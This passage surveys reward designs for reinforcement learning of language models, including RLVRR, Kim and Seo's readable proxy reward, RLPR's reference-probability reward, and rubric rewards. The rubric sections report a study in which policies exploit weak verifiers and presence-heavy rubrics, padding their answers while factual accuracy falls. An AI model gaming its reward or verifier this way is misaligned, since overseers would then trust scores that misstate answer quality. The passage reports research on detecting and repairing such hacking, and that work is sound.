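RLVRR also improved models that their developers had already tuned as assistants. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 40.9 to 46.3, while using BLEU as the reward lowered it to 39.4. Both runs used GRPO, so the drop probably came from the way BLEU compares texts.

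In tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, the method still scored higher than BLEU when keywords were picked at random after removing common words (27.0 against 23.8), though the full method reached 31.1. Without the style reward, it scored 28.3, just below the reward model's 28.8.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, keywords and style checks, so human judgment affects the reward mainly through the data used to train that model. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama3-70B-Instruct lowered RLVRR's average from 31.1 to 28.9.

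### A reward model rebuilt from readable features

RLVRR's style checks are simple enough for a person to read, unlike the workings of a reward model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reproduce a reward model's behavior using only readable features. They started with length, because earlier studies had found that human raters favor long answers, and added features until they could reproduce the behavior.

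Their final formula treats two kinds of prompt differently. Open-ended prompts allow many answers, while closed ones call for a specific answer:

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{words}}{100}\cdot U\cdot \text{sim}(\text{prompt},\text{answer}) & \text{open-ended}\\[6pt] U\cdot f\big(\text{sim}(\text{reference},\text{answer})\big) & \text{closed.}\end{cases}$$

$U$ is the share of the answer's three-word sequences that are distinct, which penalizes repetition, and sim is embedding similarity. The function $f$ stretches the similarity to the same range as the length term. The reward uses the reference only for closed prompts. GPT-4 sorted the prompts, and the authors agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

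Kim and Seo used the reward model StarlingRM-34B as the measure of true quality. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with PPO and checked every 1,000 steps whether the StarlingRM-34B score was still rising. With length as the only reward, the score rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell steadily. Adding the repetition penalty made the fall smaller. Also rewarding relevance to the prompt prevented the fall on one of two datasets, and the full formula prevented it on both.

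The next table comes from the second dataset, AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 judged the wins, and the last column gives ROUGE-L on a collection of other language tasks.

| Reward | Win rate | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length, repetition and relevance to the prompt | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full formula, with references | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |

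Using the reference for closed prompts lowered the win rate by 4 points but kept the model's score on the other tasks from falling. Some of the drops in the last column may come from longer answers rather than lost ability, because ROUGE-L penalizes extra words when the reference is short.

This method uses human judgment in the references and the choice of features. But one judge in the experiment, StarlingRM-34B, was trained on AI feedback, and the other was GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that a few simple features can reproduce much of language models' preferences, which may differ from people's.

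### RLPR: how probable the reference becomes

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy's own probabilities as the scorer. The policy writes its reasoning and then a final answer. A program replaces that answer with the reference and runs the policy over the text to find the probability $p_i$ that it gives each token of the reference. The reward is the average:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i\in y^*}p_i.$$

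If the reasoning leads toward the reference, the model assigns the reference's tokens a higher probability and the reward rises. A synonym can earn partial credit, since a model that assigns a high probability to "lowered" may also assign a fair probability to "reduced".

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole reference, but one unlikely token can then dominate the score. Yu and colleagues compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, but the averages are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. Using a likelihood instead of the average lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

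Some references are easy to predict without any reasoning. The team therefore subtracts the score $r'$ that the reference gets when the policy skips the reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Subtracting $r'$ alone has no effect under GRPO, because $r'$ is constant within each group. The limit can still matter, because all reasoning that makes the reference less probable gets the same reward of 0. Removing this step lowered accuracy on TheoremQA by 2.7 points.

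The team also drops prompts whose eight answers get nearly equal rewards, because GRPO would mostly magnify noise on them. Without this filter, accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 77,000 reasoning questions outside mathematics. The model's average score on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9 to 56.1. Training with a reward from hand-written answer-checking rules gave 54.7, and a method that used a specially trained checking model gave 54.8.

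The reward was tested directly against the judgments of human annotators, who marked sampled answers to 100 prompts as correct or incorrect. On general questions, the rules separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.61, and the checking model with 0.69. The probability reward did better than both, even when the probabilities came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the reward tracks correctness, which is narrower than preference.

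RLPR replaces the policy's final answer with the reference before computing the reward, so two outputs with the same reasoning get the same reward even if one ends with a worse answer. This matters little when a short answer follows directly from the reasoning, but it matters more in a letter or an essay, where the final text is what the reader sees. A long reference may also weaken the signal, since its earlier words make its later ones easy to predict regardless of the reasoning.

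Even so, RLPR came within 0.6 points of the reward model in Jiang and colleagues' open-ended tests. RLPR needs no ratings, so human judgment influences it mainly through the references.

### Rubrics: a checklist in place of a text

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model, called the *verifier*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Some researchers generate rubrics from reference answers, which turns the reference into a checklist. If criterion $k$ has a positive weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

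$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric can also list faults, in which case the answer earns the weight by avoiding them.

Unlike a keyword, a rubric criterion can be met in any wording. But a policy can raise its score by exploiting either the verifier's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

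#### Exploiting the verifier

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers. Every 25 steps, they measured how many of the newly accepted criteria all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
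| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had leveled off. That policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way.

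The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a statement that was on topic but didn't make the specific point required. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often.

This difference was hard to predict from how well the verifiers agreed with people on fixed answers. The weak verifier had an F1 score of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 when compared with medical experts' judgments of whether answers met criteria, though the experts judged different prompts and answers from those in the training runs.

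Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the policy made those answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward gave no such signal under the weak verifier.

#### Exploiting the rubric

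The second problem remained even with a better verifier. Three judge models compared the starting model's answers with those of the model after medical training with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

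The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Such a rubric is close to a pure recall score, so it encourages padding, as ROUGE recall does. After training, answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove the cause.

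In the comparison without the rubric, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which would somewhat favor the starting model. The judges were language models, and the check against human experts covered individual criteria, not overall preference, so people might reject the longer answers less often.

Human judgment enters a rubric reward through whoever writes the criteria and through the verifier's training data. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but the training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, so people had less direct control over the criteria.

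#### Proposed repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a verifier known biases so they can observe when a policy begins to exploit each one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

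Leaving out criteria at random cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't list. If missing penalties cause the long, error-prone answers, those penalties have to be added to the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing rubrics with more negative criteria.
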